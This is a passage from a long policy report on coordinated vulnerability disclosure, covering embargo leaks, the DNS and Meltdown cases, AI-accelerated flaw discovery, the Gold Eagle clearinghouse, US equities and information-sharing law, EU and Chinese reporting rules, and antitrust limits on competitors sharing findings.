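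According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, the team that handles processor flaws cannot sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body. Its developers instead pledge to keep the information confidential. Anyone who breaks the pledge is excluded from the current case and future ones, which the team calls a highly effective deterrent. That is plausible for people whose standing depends on working with one another for years, but the threat of exclusion would probably work less well on a bank employee who attends one briefing.

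The same rules help prevent accidental leaks. Each case has its own encrypted mailing list, and the response team checks every subscriber. Members may not discuss the flaw elsewhere or test patches on their employer's shared machines, where colleagues might notice the code. However, the Linux Foundation's technical staff could read the messages, and only their employment contracts require them to keep the contents confidential.

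Access logs record who opened which report and when. They can help trace a leak or raise an alarm when someone downloads 500 reports overnight, but they cannot record what a member tells a friend in conversation.

Because embargoes often fail, members also need a plan for early disclosure. Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* lists responding quickly to early disclosure among the principles in FIRST's guidelines for flaws that affect several suppliers. In the checkout case, the volunteers could decide in advance that an attack or a journalist's phone call ends the embargo, and write a short warning telling shops to switch off the delivery-instructions box. If the secret gets out on day 20, before the patch is ready, the shops can protect themselves within minutes.

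### The DNS meeting of 2008

Early in 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server looking up a name attached a random number to its question and accepted the first answer with the same number. The number had only 65,536 possible values, and an attacker who guessed it could send a bank's customers to a fake site.

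Guessing had seemed impractical because after one wrong guess the server would store the genuine answer, often for hours. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could ask about endless invented names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, and get a new guess with each. One correct guess could redirect people trying to visit the real site.

On 31 March 2008, 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released their patches together on 8 July, 99 days later. The patches made servers vary the port, or numbered channel, from which they sent each question, so an attacker had to guess the port as well. Experts had recommended this precaution for years. People who compared the old and new code could see the added protection but not the attack method that had made it urgent.

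Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July, Thomas Dullien, a researcher outside the group, published a nearly correct guess. The security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed, then posted its own explanation by mistake. It soon removed the post, but copies had already spread, and working attack code appeared within two days.

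The secret lasted more than three months while outsiders did not know there was anything to look for. It lasted another 13 days after the announcement, which gave careful operators time to install the patch but left the others exposed. The suppliers did well to choose a repair that revealed so little. Matasano's mistake shows that an explanation written for release day needs as much protection as the original report.

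### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws let a program use those traces to work out data it had no permission to read, such as another program's passwords.

Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported the first of the flaws to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers found the flaws independently in the following months. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report.

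The companies failed to keep Meltdown secret until the planned disclosure date. Linux developers had to prepare the defence partly in public, and outsiders noticed how urgently they were making a change that would slow computers down. In late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's chips did not need the change, which gave readers a strong hint about the flaw. The Register, a technology site, reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

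Several organisations that could have helped had still not been told. Intel later told Congress that it had not alerted US-CERT, then the government's cyber response team, before the news broke, because it had seen no sign that hackers were using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. CERT/CC also learned of the flaws from the public disclosure. In its first advisory, it told people to replace their processors, but it soon changed this to installing updates.

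Smaller cloud companies had to start work on the day attackers learned of the flaws, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been preparing for months. Greg Kroah-Hartman later complained that Intel had prevented the companies that package Linux from working together, so each developed its own fix. Even after the long embargo, Intel told customers in late January to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

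The Linux kernel documentation now has rules that would prevent much of this. Under these rules, whoever reports a processor flaw should list everyone who already knows about it, so that the engineers involved can talk to one another. The response team can bring in any expert it needs, and the reporter has five working days to object. The rules also discourage prolonging an embargo to suit a conference date, because developers must keep updating the secret patches as the rest of Linux changes.

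Both groups left people out, but the DNS group included suppliers who could write the patches together. Intel's secrecy separated people who were repairing the same software. A need-to-know list is too short if it keeps such people apart, even if nobody on it leaks.

### How likely is a leak?

Suppose each of the n members of a group has the same probability p of leaking during an embargo, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep the secret is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how this chance grows with n for two invented values of p.

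| Members | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,643 | 81% | Almost 100% |

CERT/CC uses the lower value in its own example. The last row is the number of suppliers CERT/CC notified about the Log4j flaw, and it believes it missed some. Nobody has measured p, so the table is useful for comparing groups but not for predicting whether a particular embargo will hold.

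In practice, some members are more careful than others. If 49 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. Removing the careless member reduces it to about 5%, while removing ten of the careful ones hardly changes it. A convenor can therefore reduce the risk more by checking members' security than by limiting their number.

Leaks are also not independent. If 50 members read reports through the same website, one break-in exposes all of them. When leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same p. But each break-in does more damage, and a smaller group using the same website would still be exposed to that risk.

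The formula also leaves out time. If each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week, the risk of a leak is about 33% for either 50 members over eight weeks or 200 members over two weeks. This supports CERT/CC's view that a short embargo protects more reliably than a small group. A coordinator can tell many more suppliers without increasing the risk if they need only a few days to finish their patches.

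### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. According to a summary of the report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor.

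The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, but Anthropic confirmed part of the story, telling CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. It said it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment, including in its own systems. Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome, so outsiders don't know how long the group kept its access.

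David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access. The n in the formula should therefore be the number of people with access, including contractors, not just the number of member organisations. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had gained access.

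There is no public report that the group copied the model or saw a partner's list of unpatched flaws. But someone with the same model can search the same code and find some of the flaws that Project Glasswing's members are keeping secret. The members could follow every embargo rule and still have those flaws discovered because a contractor's account gave a stranger access to the model.

### The danger of a central store

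A clearinghouse may hold thousands of unpatched flaws in products from many companies, far more than the few an intruder may find by breaking into one software company. Cybersecurity Dive expected criminal gangs and hostile governments to do everything they could to get into the VINCE database. Moussouris asked why they would attack more than a thousand projects and companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

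In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had broken into its bug-tracking system using the password of a privileged user, who had reused it on another site. The intruder had read reports on 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already patched most of them, but believed that the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users. It then required a second proof of identity at login and reduced the number of people with privileged access.

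The US government has had its own lapses. Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's site that credentials for CISA's Amazon cloud accounts had sat in a public code repository for six months. In June a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the NSA had told him that the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The NSA declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stresses that this was an authorised test, but its results give little reason to assume that a government network would protect a store of flaws from an attacker with a comparable model.

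Moussouris recommends "zero trust", strict control of access and planning for a breach. Zero trust means that a system checks every request, even from someone already inside the network. An analyst responsible for water systems could open reports about those systems but not about banks, and an attempt to download everything would raise an alarm. Planning for a breach includes keeping logs that show which reports an intruder read, so staff can warn the maintainers of the affected software the same day.

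The clearinghouse could also store less, perhaps keeping only the product's name and a short description and leaving the working exploit with the maintainer. That would make stolen records less useful, but analysts would find it harder to confirm flaws and spot duplicates. Faster patching would reduce the number of unpatched flaws in the store without making analysts' work harder. If 100 reports arrive each week and the average flaw takes 20 weeks to patch, the store will hold about 2,000 unpatched flaws. Reducing the delay to ten weeks would halve that number.

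Anthropic's own records of thousands of unpatched flaws are already a valuable target, so the problem did not start with Gold Eagle. The strongest argument against a central clearinghouse is that it gives attackers a second place to steal the same information. The added risk could still be worth taking if the clearinghouse gets patches out sooner.

#### The Treasury breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, announced that somebody had gained access to a "limited subset" of its systems. This might look like an example of the danger described above, because the Treasury leads Gold Eagle. But Otto (2026) reports in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that FinCEN did not name those systems or explain how the intruder got in.

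FinCEN took some systems offline but kept its website for filing bank reports running. Investigators had no evidence of a breach of the databases holding those reports or company ownership records, according to Greig (2026) in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. The FBI and CISA joined the investigation. At a congressional hearing a week later, Representative Maxine Waters cited the breach as a reason to doubt that regulators took cyber threats seriously, according to Bracken (2026) in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

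None of these reports connects the intrusion to Gold Eagle or to any store of unpatched flaws. Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports through VINCE, and there is no public evidence that FinCEN holds copies.

### How AI shortens an embargo

An embargo cannot bind someone who finds the flaw independently. This risk was modest before the current AI models. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the zero-days in a private stockpile within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If AI raised the yearly figure to 50%, the chance would be about 16%, and at 90% it would be about 43%.

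The true figure is unknown, but it has probably risen a lot, judging by the duplicate discoveries in NGINX and Linux. More than 100 security specialists told the US government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. Many said they regularly used other models for the same work. They were asking officials to lift restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to play down what made its models special, but Britain's GC3 reached a similar conclusion from its own hackathons. An unpatched flaw is therefore poorly protected if its secrecy depends on nobody else having access to Mythos.

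The patch can also reveal the flaw. In the checkout program, an attacker can see from the one added line where to send 101 characters. In 2008, skilled people needed days to turn a less obvious change into an attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that hackers could use AI to create exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes. It gave no source for that figure, and Elbaz estimated a few hours for the Java flaw. Even a few hours is too short for a hospital to test and install an update.

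Keeping the technical explanation secret after a patch therefore buys less time than it used to. Preparing users before the patch comes out may help more. In October 2022 the OpenSSL project, which makes widely used encryption software, gave a week's notice of an important security fix without saying what was wrong, so administrators could arrange for staff to be available on the release day. The Linux kernel documentation rules out such notice for processor flaws, and everyone gets those patches at the same moment. Advance notice also encourages attackers to start searching, as Kaminsky's announcement did, so it works better when the wait is days rather than weeks.

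Shorter embargoes are harder on volunteers. A maintainer with 50 reports to check cannot write a good patch in a week, even if an attacker might find the flaw in two. Coordinators may have to set different embargoes for different flaws, with the shortest for those that a public model finds easily. They could test how easily a flaw is found by having a few widely available models search the same code. If several find the flaw within a day, a 90-day embargo offers little protection, and it may be better to publish a temporary workaround before the patch is ready.

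### Trading on an unpatched flaw

Someone who knows about a serious flaw can make money without hacking anyone. If the news is likely to lower the supplier's share price, they can sell shares or bet on a fall before the announcement. US law prohibits this when the information is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the trader breaches a duty by using it. In February 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, warned that information about a company's cybersecurity risks could be material.

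The supplier's own employees owe that duty to its shareholders. Embargo members from other companies may owe one to whoever confided in them. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Under an SEC rule, agreeing to keep information confidential can create such a duty.

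The wording of the agreement may still matter. In the SEC's insider trading case against the investor Mark Cuban, a federal judge ruled in 2009 that a promise of secrecy was not enough for liability without a promise not to trade. An appeals court revived the case without settling the point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. Embargo terms that explicitly forbid trading would avoid this argument.

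In 2016 the independent security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It reported the flaws to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet on St. Jude's share price falling. Muddy Waters published the claims, the shares dropped, and St. Jude sued for defamation. This was not ordinary insider trading, because MedSec had done its own research and had not promised St. Jude secrecy. But a finder who profits from alarming news has less reason to wait for a patch, which puts patients at risk.

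The Meltdown and Spectre embargo shows that secrecy can lead to suspicions of insider trading even when no one is charged. On 29 November 2017, while the flaws were still secret, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold about 890,000 shares and options. He kept the 250,000 shares the company required him to hold. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a prearranged plan. He had adopted that plan in October, several months after Horn reported the flaws to Intel. US authorities never charged him.

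Most flaws are of little use for this kind of trading. Large software companies patch dozens every month with no visible effect on their share prices, and many open-source projects have no shares to trade. The danger is greater with rare discoveries that could affect a whole industry, such as the one behind December's encryption briefings. There seems to be no public record of a prosecution over a flaw shared at a 2026 convening.

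Companies can bar employees on an embargo list from trading the affected vendor's shares until the flaw is public. They also need to be discreet about the ban, because if they announced that staff may not trade Oracle shares, staff would know where to look for the flaw. Compliance officers at investment banks already avoid this problem by keeping a confidential watch list and reviewing employees' trades individually, so the rest of the staff never learn which companies are on the list.

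## What agencies, regulators and courts may do with shared vulnerabilities

Agencies that learn of an unpatched flaw have conflicting interests. If a finder reports a flaw in software that banks use, CISA will want it patched quickly. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave it unpatched if a hostile government's bank runs the same software. A banking supervisor might ask why an American bank had not found it sooner.

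Departments with these interests run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Treasury leads it and houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, helps manage it. A White House process governs when agencies may keep a flaw secret for their own use, and the 2015 information-sharing act limits what they may do with information that companies volunteer. Officials have not publicly explained how either applies to Gold Eagle.

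### Patch it or use it

The NSA found a flaw in Windows and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It used the exploit for years before telling Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group known as the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit a month later. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

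The government already had a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means different agencies' interests in a flaw. EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* traces the procedure to a working group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2008 and 2009. In 2013 a presidential review group recommended disclosing every zero-day unless there was a clear national security need to keep it. The White House published a new charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the charter as a response to demands for openness that had grown after the Shadow Brokers leaks.

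Under the charter, an agency that finds a zero-day reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to object to the finder's recommendation. If they disagree, their specialists have another seven business days to settle the matter. If the specialists can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which represents ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

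Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a file-transfer program that American hospitals and a foreign weapons laboratory both use. The board would consider how widely Americans use the program, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether hospitals would install a patch. It would weigh that against what the NSA could learn from the laboratory and whether the NSA had another way in. Under the charter, the board would also consider the effects on relations with industry and other countries. If it votes to disclose the flaw, an agency should tell the supplier within seven business days where possible. The board reconsiders a vote for secrecy a year later.

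AI strengthens the case for disclosure, because outsiders are probably much more likely to find the same flaw now than when RAND studied the question in 2017. A flaw the NSA keeps secret would therefore endanger American hospitals sooner, and the agency might soon lose its advantage anyway.

The number of flaws is also a problem for the board. The intelligence director's office reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but did not reveal how many it kept. OpenAI's single run on Linux produced 948. The board could not discuss that many one by one, so it would need rules for whole classes of flaws, and the published charter has none.

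The exceptions are broad. Tom's Hardware's *How US Government Reveals Security Vulnerabilities* notes that agencies may withhold a flaw for "operational or intelligence-gathering purposes", but the board can decide to do that under the ordinary rules. Some flaws never reach a vote, because an agency has promised a foreign government or a private seller to keep them secret, or because they are part of a sensitive operation. A classified annex contains the details. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool without learning how it worked.

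### Does the process cover Gold Eagle?

No published rule appears to answer this. Neither Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 nor the White House's launch announcement mentions the equities process. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists related questions that officials had left open, including how long participants would keep findings to themselves and whether a software company could warn its customers.

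The charter covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the supplier is aware of it. If a finder tells a maintainer and Gold Eagle on the same day, the flaw therefore falls outside the process. If the finder tells only Gold Eagle, the flaw falls within the process only if the government "discovers" a flaw by receiving someone else's report, which the charter does not settle.

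Any flaws Gold Eagle finds in its own searches would be the government's discoveries, so the process should cover them unless another exception applies. The charter exempts flaws found through security research or incident response if agencies intend to disclose them quickly. Because Gold Eagle exists to get flaws patched, officials could reasonably claim this exemption for everything it handles, but they have not said publicly that they do.

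An exemption would not stop an agency from using a flaw before it is patched. The government uses the equities process to decide whether to tell the supplier about a flaw. A supplier that already knows may still need 90 days to write a patch, and the charter does not prohibit the NSA from exploiting the flaw during that time.

It is still unclear whether the NSA can read the reports. The team behind VINCE works at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon sponsors. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that federally funded centres of this kind must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which is why companies trust them with secrets. But the centres also owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs, and the law firm warns that this duty could conflict with what submitters expect. CISA's plan to move its cases to its own platform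 this autumn may have reduced the problem. There is no public evidence that an agency has exploited a flaw from Gold Eagle.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reassure companies that feared lawsuits or regulatory action if they shared what they knew about attacks. The act protects voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose.

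A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a criminal's server or a method of getting past a login. The definition expressly includes security vulnerabilities, so a description of the missing length check in the checkout program would qualify. The 101-character text would probably qualify too, as a method of exploiting the flaw. An internal memo about which manager ignored the flaw probably would not, because it isn't necessary to describe or identify the threat.

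A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. Examples include a patch and a rule that blocks long delivery instructions. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems without consent, so the act does not protect a shop that hacks the thief's computer.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If the shop's proof of concept includes a real customer's address, it should replace it with an invented one. A company that meets the act's conditions gets several protections:

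| Subject | What the act provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims against a private company for sharing or receiving the information | It does not cover claims about the flaw itself |
| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information | The company's own copies remain open to court orders |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing with the government does not waive them | The act does not create a privilege where none existed |
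| Regulation | Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities | Officials may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Other government uses | Agencies may use it only for purposes the act lists | The list includes some criminal investigations |

The act also has an antitrust exemption, which matters when the companies sharing are competitors.

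The last row of the table is directly relevant to the NSA. The permitted purposes include protecting computer systems, identifying the source of a threat, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes such as identity theft and espionage. They do not include gathering foreign intelligence, so on a plain reading, an agency may not keep a flaw for spying if a company submitted it under the act. This restriction is firmer than any in the equities charter because Congress enacted it.

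An agency could still argue that breaking into a hostile hacker's server helps to identify a threat. The company would also struggle to enforce the restriction, since it would probably never learn that the NSA had used its report. The restriction applies only to submissions that qualify under the act, and it is unclear whether those sent through Gold Eagle do.

### Did the act lapse?

Congress moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 through a temporary spending measure, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk, 2026) confirmed the extension in November.

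CISA 2015 had lapsed twice before. Its original ten years ended on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it in November, let it expire again at the end of January 2026, and restored it days later. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry. A company that shared a flaw during a gap therefore ended up protected, but its lawyers could not have promised this at the time.

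Industry widely supports a longer renewal. On 1 November, thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders to keep section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, which would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, as the main obstacle, because he wants the renewal to address free speech. In July the Senate also fell short of the votes needed to begin debating its version of the defence bill, and on 17 November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with disputes over military spending and Iran unresolved.

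The act continues to protect information that companies share before it expires. A report sent on 10 December would stay protected even if Congress did nothing, but one sent on 12 December would not be protected unless Congress renewed the act or later made a renewal retroactive. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*, written after the first lapse, warned that without the act's protection companies might face claims under wiretapping and privacy laws, as well as requests for the records they had given the government. A plain description of a flaw contains little private data, so the privacy risk is greater for companies that share attack logs.

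Several industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration had "made clear" that Gold Eagle depended on the act. The associations were lobbying for the act's renewal, but their account is plausible because section 2(d) gives companies no legal protection of its own.

### A bank reports its own flaw

Suppose a state-chartered bank in New York scans its website with an AI model on 1 October 2026. The model finds that a customer who changes one number in a web address can read another customer's statements. The bank suspects that other banks bought the same code, so it reports the flaw to Gold Eagle the next day. Thieves copy 10,000 statements on 5 November, and the bank repairs the site on 20 November.

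If the report qualifies under the act, the Federal Reserve, which is the bank's federal supervisor, cannot use it as the basis for an enforcement action against the bank's lawful activities. But the Fed's examiners can ask for the bank's own scan results and repair records, and the act does not prevent them from using what they find there. They might also argue that leaving the flaw open for 50 days broke the rules on protecting customer data, so it was not a "lawful" activity. If the examiners asked for the records only because they had seen the Gold Eagle report, the bank could object that they had used the report to regulate it. It is unclear how far the act's ban extends to evidence found this way.

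Staying out of Gold Eagle might carry its own regulatory risk. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), banking agencies may eventually regard taking part, or at least considering the clearinghouse's warnings, as sound practice. An examiner could then criticise a bank for ignoring the programme, even though the government calls it voluntary.

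The 10,000 customers could sue the bank, but a court would have to dismiss any claim that the bank had harmed them by telling Gold Eagle, provided the bank had followed the act. They would have a better chance with a claim that the bank negligently left their statements exposed for 35 days after finding the flaw, because the act does not block that claim. The act also does not stop the customers' lawyers from asking the court to order the bank to hand over its copy of the report, which would prove that the bank knew about the flaw by 2 October.

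New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) also supervises the bank. The act's limit on regulatory use binds state governments too, so the DFS may not fine the bank on the basis of the report. But state rules would probably separately require the bank to notify the DFS of the theft within 72 hours, and the DFS could then investigate under its own powers. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the DFS has already advised firms to review how fast they find and repair flaws in light of AI, and fifty days would look slow against that advice.

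A submission could therefore expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, as the cybersecurity lawyer in Pape's American Banker article warned. In this example, though, most of that risk comes from the flaw and the delay. The bank's scan results would show what it knew and when, even if it had never contacted Gold Eagle. A submission adds the most risk for a bank that keeps poor records, and regulators would have little sympathy for a bank that stayed silent for that reason.

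A more serious uncertainty is how the report is submitted. When a company shares with the federal government, the liability shield generally applies only if it uses a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, with an exception for telling its own federal regulator about a threat. K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform meets this condition. A court might treat Carnegie Mellon as a private recipient. The liability shield could still apply then, because the act also protects sharing between private organisations, but the bank would have more trouble claiming the protections for information given to the government, including the limit on how regulators can use it. A platform run by CISA would probably be safer, since CISA is part of Homeland Security.

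The bank could reduce the risk by also using the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, as K&L Gates suggests. Homeland Security runs it under a 2002 law that does not depend on the 2015 act's renewals. Once officials accept a submission, they must keep it out of public records. If the company made the submission in good faith, the law also bars agencies and private plaintiffs from using it directly in a civil case, though they may use the same facts if they obtain them independently. The paperwork takes time, so the programme suits one serious flaw in a bank's own system better than 500 reports from a model.

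Outside finders have weaker protection. A researcher who found the bank's flaw by changing the number in the address and opening a stranger's statement might have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. K&L Gates stresses that this is only a policy. A future administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop the bank from suing the researcher.

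### Mandatory reporting in Europe and China

Under the American system, the bank does not have to tell Gold Eagle about an unexploited flaw. The European Union and China both require some suppliers to report flaws to the state, but under very different conditions.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Suppliers of network products in China |
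| What triggers the duty | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw | Learning of a flaw, exploited or not |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Who receives the report | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

Suppose a company sells the same router in Germany and China, and its engineers find a flaw at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The Chinese reporting deadline is 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and no EU reporting duty applies yet. If the company learns three weeks later that criminals are using the flaw, it has 24 hours to warn the European authorities. It must send fuller details within 72 hours of learning of the attack, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The EU reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market.

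The EU requires reports only of flaws that have been exploited. This makes its collection of reports less dangerous, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw in it. It also keeps the number of reports manageable when AI finds hundreds of unexploited flaws. The Chinese rule covers those flaws too, and a supplier may have to report some of them before its staff have finished checking whether they are real.

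Neither system removes the temptation to use the reports for spying. In 2023 dozens of security specialists, including some at Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned EU lawmakers that a list of unpatched flaws would attract hackers and intelligence agencies. The lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries for good security reasons. The specialists had also asked for a ban on governments using the reports for intelligence, but the act does not expressly include one.

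The evidence of such use is stronger for China. Writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded that the ministry's reports also reached organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher may therefore report a flaw to the American company that supplies the software, but apparently not to Gold Eagle.

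China has punished a company that was slow to tell the government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw in Log4j to its maintainers, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry learned of it from others about two weeks later and suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

Chinese companies that join an embargo now face a conflict between its terms and Chinese law. A coordinator who includes a Chinese supplier should assume that the Chinese government will know about the flaw within two days, perhaps months before there is a patch. If the coordinator excluded the supplier, the supplier's customers, many of them outside China, would have no patch on release day.

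## Antitrust law and competitors who share findings

Companies that need to agree on a patch date often sell competing products. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and US prosecutors can treat some of them as crimes even if the companies meant well. Competitors can share the details of a flaw with little legal risk, but the risk rises sharply if they also discuss prices, shut out a rival or agree to slow the development of AI.

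In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to waive antitrust law for some conversations between AI developers. He was concerned with the pace of AI development, and conversations about that raise much harder legal questions than conversations about a software flaw such as a missing length check.

### Why a meeting of rivals creates risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. A company that commits a criminal violation faces a fine of up to $100 million, sometimes more, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times the harm they suffered.

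Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their motives or effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output. If two firms that sell AI code-scanning agree to charge at least $10,000 a scan, a court won't ask whether $10,000 was a fair price.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effect on competition, under a test called the rule of reason. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). Whoever sues must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then reply that it also has a benefit, such as a better product. They still lose if a less harmful agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

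A meeting can expose competitors to an antitrust claim even if nobody makes an explicit agreement. Suppose engineers from the two scanning firms meet in June to discuss a flaw, and both firms raise their price to $12,000 in July. Matching prices alone don't prove a conspiracy, because one firm may have copied the other. But if the engineers also talked about their firms' pricing plans, a court could infer that the firms had agreed on the increase. Minutes showing that the engineers discussed only the flaw would help the firms defend themselves.

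Two recent cases show that antitrust risk depends heavily on the type of information competitors share. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes lawsuits over casino hotels that set room rates with software from the same supplier. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived the case against hotels in Atlantic City. It found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the hotels gave the software current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information.

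Gold Eagle and the industry hubs also pool private information, but a rival learns nothing about next month's prices from a description of faulty code. A report becomes riskier if it also includes how many customers run each version or when the company plans to retire the product.

Companies still risk breaking antitrust law when government officials attend their meetings. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that officials knew of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity because they had not used the formal process Congress had set up for getting permission. Informal approval wouldn't protect companies that agreed on prices at a White House or Treasury meeting either.

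### What protects the sharing of flaws

Under the 2015 information-sharing act, private organisations do not break antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or help one another to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. They can share directly with each other without anyone's permission. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

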